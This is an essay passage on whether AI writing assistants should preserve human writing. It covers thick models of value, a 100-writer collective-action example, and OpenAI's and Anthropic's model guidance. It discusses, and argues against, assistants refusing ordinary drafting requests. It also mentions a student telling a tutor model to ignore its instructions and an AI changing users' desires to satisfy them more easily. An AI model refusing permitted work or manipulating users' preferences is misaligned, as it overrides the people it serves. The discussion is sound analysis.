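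In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to align institutions as well as AI systems. They describe how a social media platform measures a user's wish for meaningful connection as "daily active users", which is then translated into advertising figures and quarterly revenue. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the user connected with anyone. The same could happen with a writing assistant if a user wants to say something true about her brother but the company counts completed drafts.

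Their remedy is "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about that separate lasting values from passing wants, addictions and social pressure. The models also record how people justify those values. A preference ranking shows that Tom chose the AI's draft over writing his own, but not whether he was busy, ashamed of his spelling or bored by speeches.

Edelman and colleagues think a list of written principles doesn't solve this. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the model should give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts as a compromise.

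Moral graph elicitation is a proposed method for finding the values a group considers wisest, based on its members' judgments. A language model interviews people about a difficult case and asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. One case was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

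A developer could run the same exercise on requests for speeches, essays and stories. It would then have to train its models on the results and let users inspect and correct how the models represent their values. It might also have to change how it makes money. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay AI companies according to how much they help those users flourish by their own standards. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. It would be difficult to measure whether an assistant has improved somebody's life, and the AI company would have a strong incentive to inflate the result.

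### A hundred writers

Tom's speech affects few people besides Tom, his fiancée and their guests. Fiction writers depend on one another more, because they share readers and learn from each other's work. An invented example shows how this dependence can cause trouble even if AI gives everyone exactly what they ask for.

Each of 100 writers decides whether to have AI write her next draft. Delegating the draft is worth 2 units to her. But each delegation costs every writer, including her, 0.05 units, because some readers lose interest in the kind of stories they all write and there is one fewer person practicing the craft. Whatever the others do, delegating leaves her better off by:

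2 − 0.05 = 1.95

If all 100 delegate, each of them bears the cost of 100 delegations and ends up with:

2 − (100 × 0.05) = −3

| Writers who delegate | Result for each who delegates | Result for each who doesn't |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | +1.95 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 0 | −2 |
| 99 | −2.95 | −4.95 |
| 100 | −3 | n/a |

The assistant has satisfied all 100 requests, but every writer is worse off than if nobody had delegated. None of the writers made a mistake. A writer who knew all these numbers would still delegate, because being the only one who didn't would leave her with −4.95. Aligning the assistant with each writer's informed preferences would therefore not change the outcome.

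This is a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leads to a result everyone dislikes. Gabriel notes that shared values help communities overcome such problems. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about people who reject a choice because it would make things worse if everyone reasoned as they do. This kind of reasoning is hard to represent in a model of individual preferences, which is one of the better arguments for the broad view.

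The result depends on the numbers, however. If each delegation made every writer worse off by 0.01 units instead of 0.05, all 100 could delegate and each would end up 1 unit better off. The example also leaves out readers. Each delegation takes 5 units from the writers in total and gives one of them 2, a net loss of 3. If each delegation also gave readers more than 3 units of enjoyment, people as a whole would be better off. A developer who wanted to protect writing would need some evidence about these amounts before concluding that delegation does more harm than good.

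### Who should respond

The assistant can't easily solve the writers' problem. It usually has access to only one conversation and no information about how many other writers are delegating. If it refuses one writer's request while the others keep delegating, she either loses 1.95 units or switches to another assistant and loses nothing.

An AI's maker can see how thousands of people use it. Suppose one company serves 60 of the 100 writers and its AI refuses to draft for them, while the other 40 delegate their drafting to a competitor's AI. The refusal leaves the company's users better off, at −2 each instead of −3. But each of them could gain 1.95 by switching to the competitor, and if they all switch, everybody is back at −3. A company with fewer than 40 of the writers would make its own users worse off by refusing even if they all stayed.

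The writers could agree among themselves, for example by starting a magazine that publishes only unassisted work. An assistant could help by reminding members of the rule when they ask it for a draft. This leaves the decision to the people who bear the burden, but each member has a reason to cheat.

A public body can set rules for every company and writer. In the example, each delegation takes a total of 4.95 units of value from the other 99 writers, so the government could charge that much for it. Writers would stop delegating ordinary work, because each delegation gains them only 1.95 units. A writer with a broken wrist who would gain 10 units would still benefit after paying the charge. No real government could measure the harm from losing practitioners so precisely, or reliably tell which drafts AI had written. It would be more practical to fund what writers are losing, through grants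 for beginners, public readings or time for writing in schools.

The narrow view therefore seems right that assistants shouldn't decide on their own to impose limits. But their maker can still measure how people's use is changing, report the changes to writers and officials, and choose defaults that make it easy for people to keep doing part of the work themselves.

### Objections to the broad view

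Someone could use the broad view to justify an assistant's refusal to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to respect people's autonomy, but they allow that an assistant might refuse to harm others directly. Stretching this exception to cover ordinary requests for a story would be a mistake, even though each delegation leaves the other writers 4.95 units worse off. A new bakery also takes customers from other bakers, and nobody thinks an accountant should refuse to help it open for that reason.

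The broad view could also freeze current customs. People once thought it rude to type a personal letter, and an assistant trained on their standards might have kept urging everyone to use a pen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a good assistant lets values change through exploration, reflection or even drift. Edelman and colleagues want models that can recognize when a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an error or making sense of two conflicting values. This helps if the old custom rested on a mistake, but less if people have merely stopped caring about handwriting, because neither attitude was a mistake.

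The most difficult objection is that a developer could present its own taste as the user's values. Edelman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't impose any single vision of a good life, comparing it to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. Yet they would exclude aims that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. One writer's love of finding the right word would therefore count as a value, but another's wish to finish the draft so that she can get paid would not. Filtering answers this way will tend to produce more reasons to preserve writing than to automate it, even when the people asked mostly want to stop doing it.

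The interviews about abortion show something similar. People who had wanted the assistant to tell the girl "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as whether she could consult trusted mentors. Many of them may have felt this expressed what they really cared about, but others could reasonably think the method had lost their main point.

Edelman and colleagues can fairly reply that such choices are unavoidable. A researcher who asks only about preferences still has to decide which options to compare, and that decision reflects an idea of what matters. Their models would at least let people inspect and dispute the assumptions.

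Outside standards might also limit a developer's discretion. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie the undefined ethical terms in its rules for Claude to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would make the terms less dependent on one company's views, but it wouldn't decide whether to preserve an activity, because Article 27 of the Declaration could support either choice. Someone defending writing could cite everyone's right to take part in cultural life, while someone who wants the AI's draft could cite everyone's right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement.

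### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, is designed to maximize users' autonomy and avoid paternalism. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's best interests, but it should respect her final decision. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that she has a weak preference for "self-actualization". This assumption goes slightly beyond the narrow view, though the user's instructions override it.

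In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as a math tutor and told it to give a 9th-grade student hints and not the answer. The student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model should keep guiding her, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. But the model protects her learning only because the developer chose to build a tutor, and the example doesn't show what it should do if she asks ordinary ChatGPT for the answer.

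OpenAI is much stricter about relationships. A section that neither developers nor users can override forbids the assistant from engaging in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for meaningful human relationships. OpenAI added the section, which discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, in October 2025 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). No comparable section covers losing the capacity or desire to write. The updates OpenAI announced in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers and with how a model handles false premises and describes its own abilities.

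The difference may be reasonable, since isolation can do more damage than giving up short stories. But it shows that OpenAI will protect one valued part of life even when users would give it up. OpenAI also considers the combined effect of many conversations, telling the assistant not to avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale," could shut some viewpoints out of public life. A rule about what happens to writing if an assistant drafts everything would use the same reasoning.

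Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance that she wouldn't. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude should simply write it. Someone who has said she wants to improve needs a different kind of help. This approach is close to alignment with informed preferences. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behavior, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

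Anthropic's test works well for a person who would regret losing a skill. It doesn't help the 100 writers, because each of them could endorse her reliance on AI after thinking carefully about it.

### When no task needs a person

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people can. Work disappears first, but many leisure activities also lose part of their purpose. Someone who jogs for her health could take a pill instead, and someone who studies could have the knowledge put straight into her brain.

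Some purposes would survive because it matters who does the task. If Tom's fiancée wants words he found himself, a machine can't give her what she wants, even if it writes a better speech. People could also keep up traditions that call for their own effort, or set themselves artificial goals, as Suits's game players do. An AI in this world could produce every result people asked for and still leave them plenty to do, as long as they kept wanting more from one another than results. The writers would have all the time they needed, but they would still depend on other people choosing to write and to read their work.

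Bostrom also supposes that people could alter their minds, for example so that they never felt bored. This is a hard case for anyone who wants to align AI with preferences. An AI could help preserve writing for people who would miss it, or it could change those people so that they didn't miss it. Either way, their preferences would end up satisfied. Anyone who thinks the second option loses something important has to say that writing is good for people beyond satisfying their preferences, or that the preferences they had before the change still count.

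Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a milder form of the problem. When someone's preferences change by drift or by choice, her new ones aren't necessarily better informed than her old ones, and an AI that tries to satisfy her current preferences may end up changing them. The researchers would let people's preferences change, but not through manipulation by an assistant. By that standard, a writer may decide for herself to stop wanting to write, but an AI shouldn't remove that desire to make her easier to satisfy.
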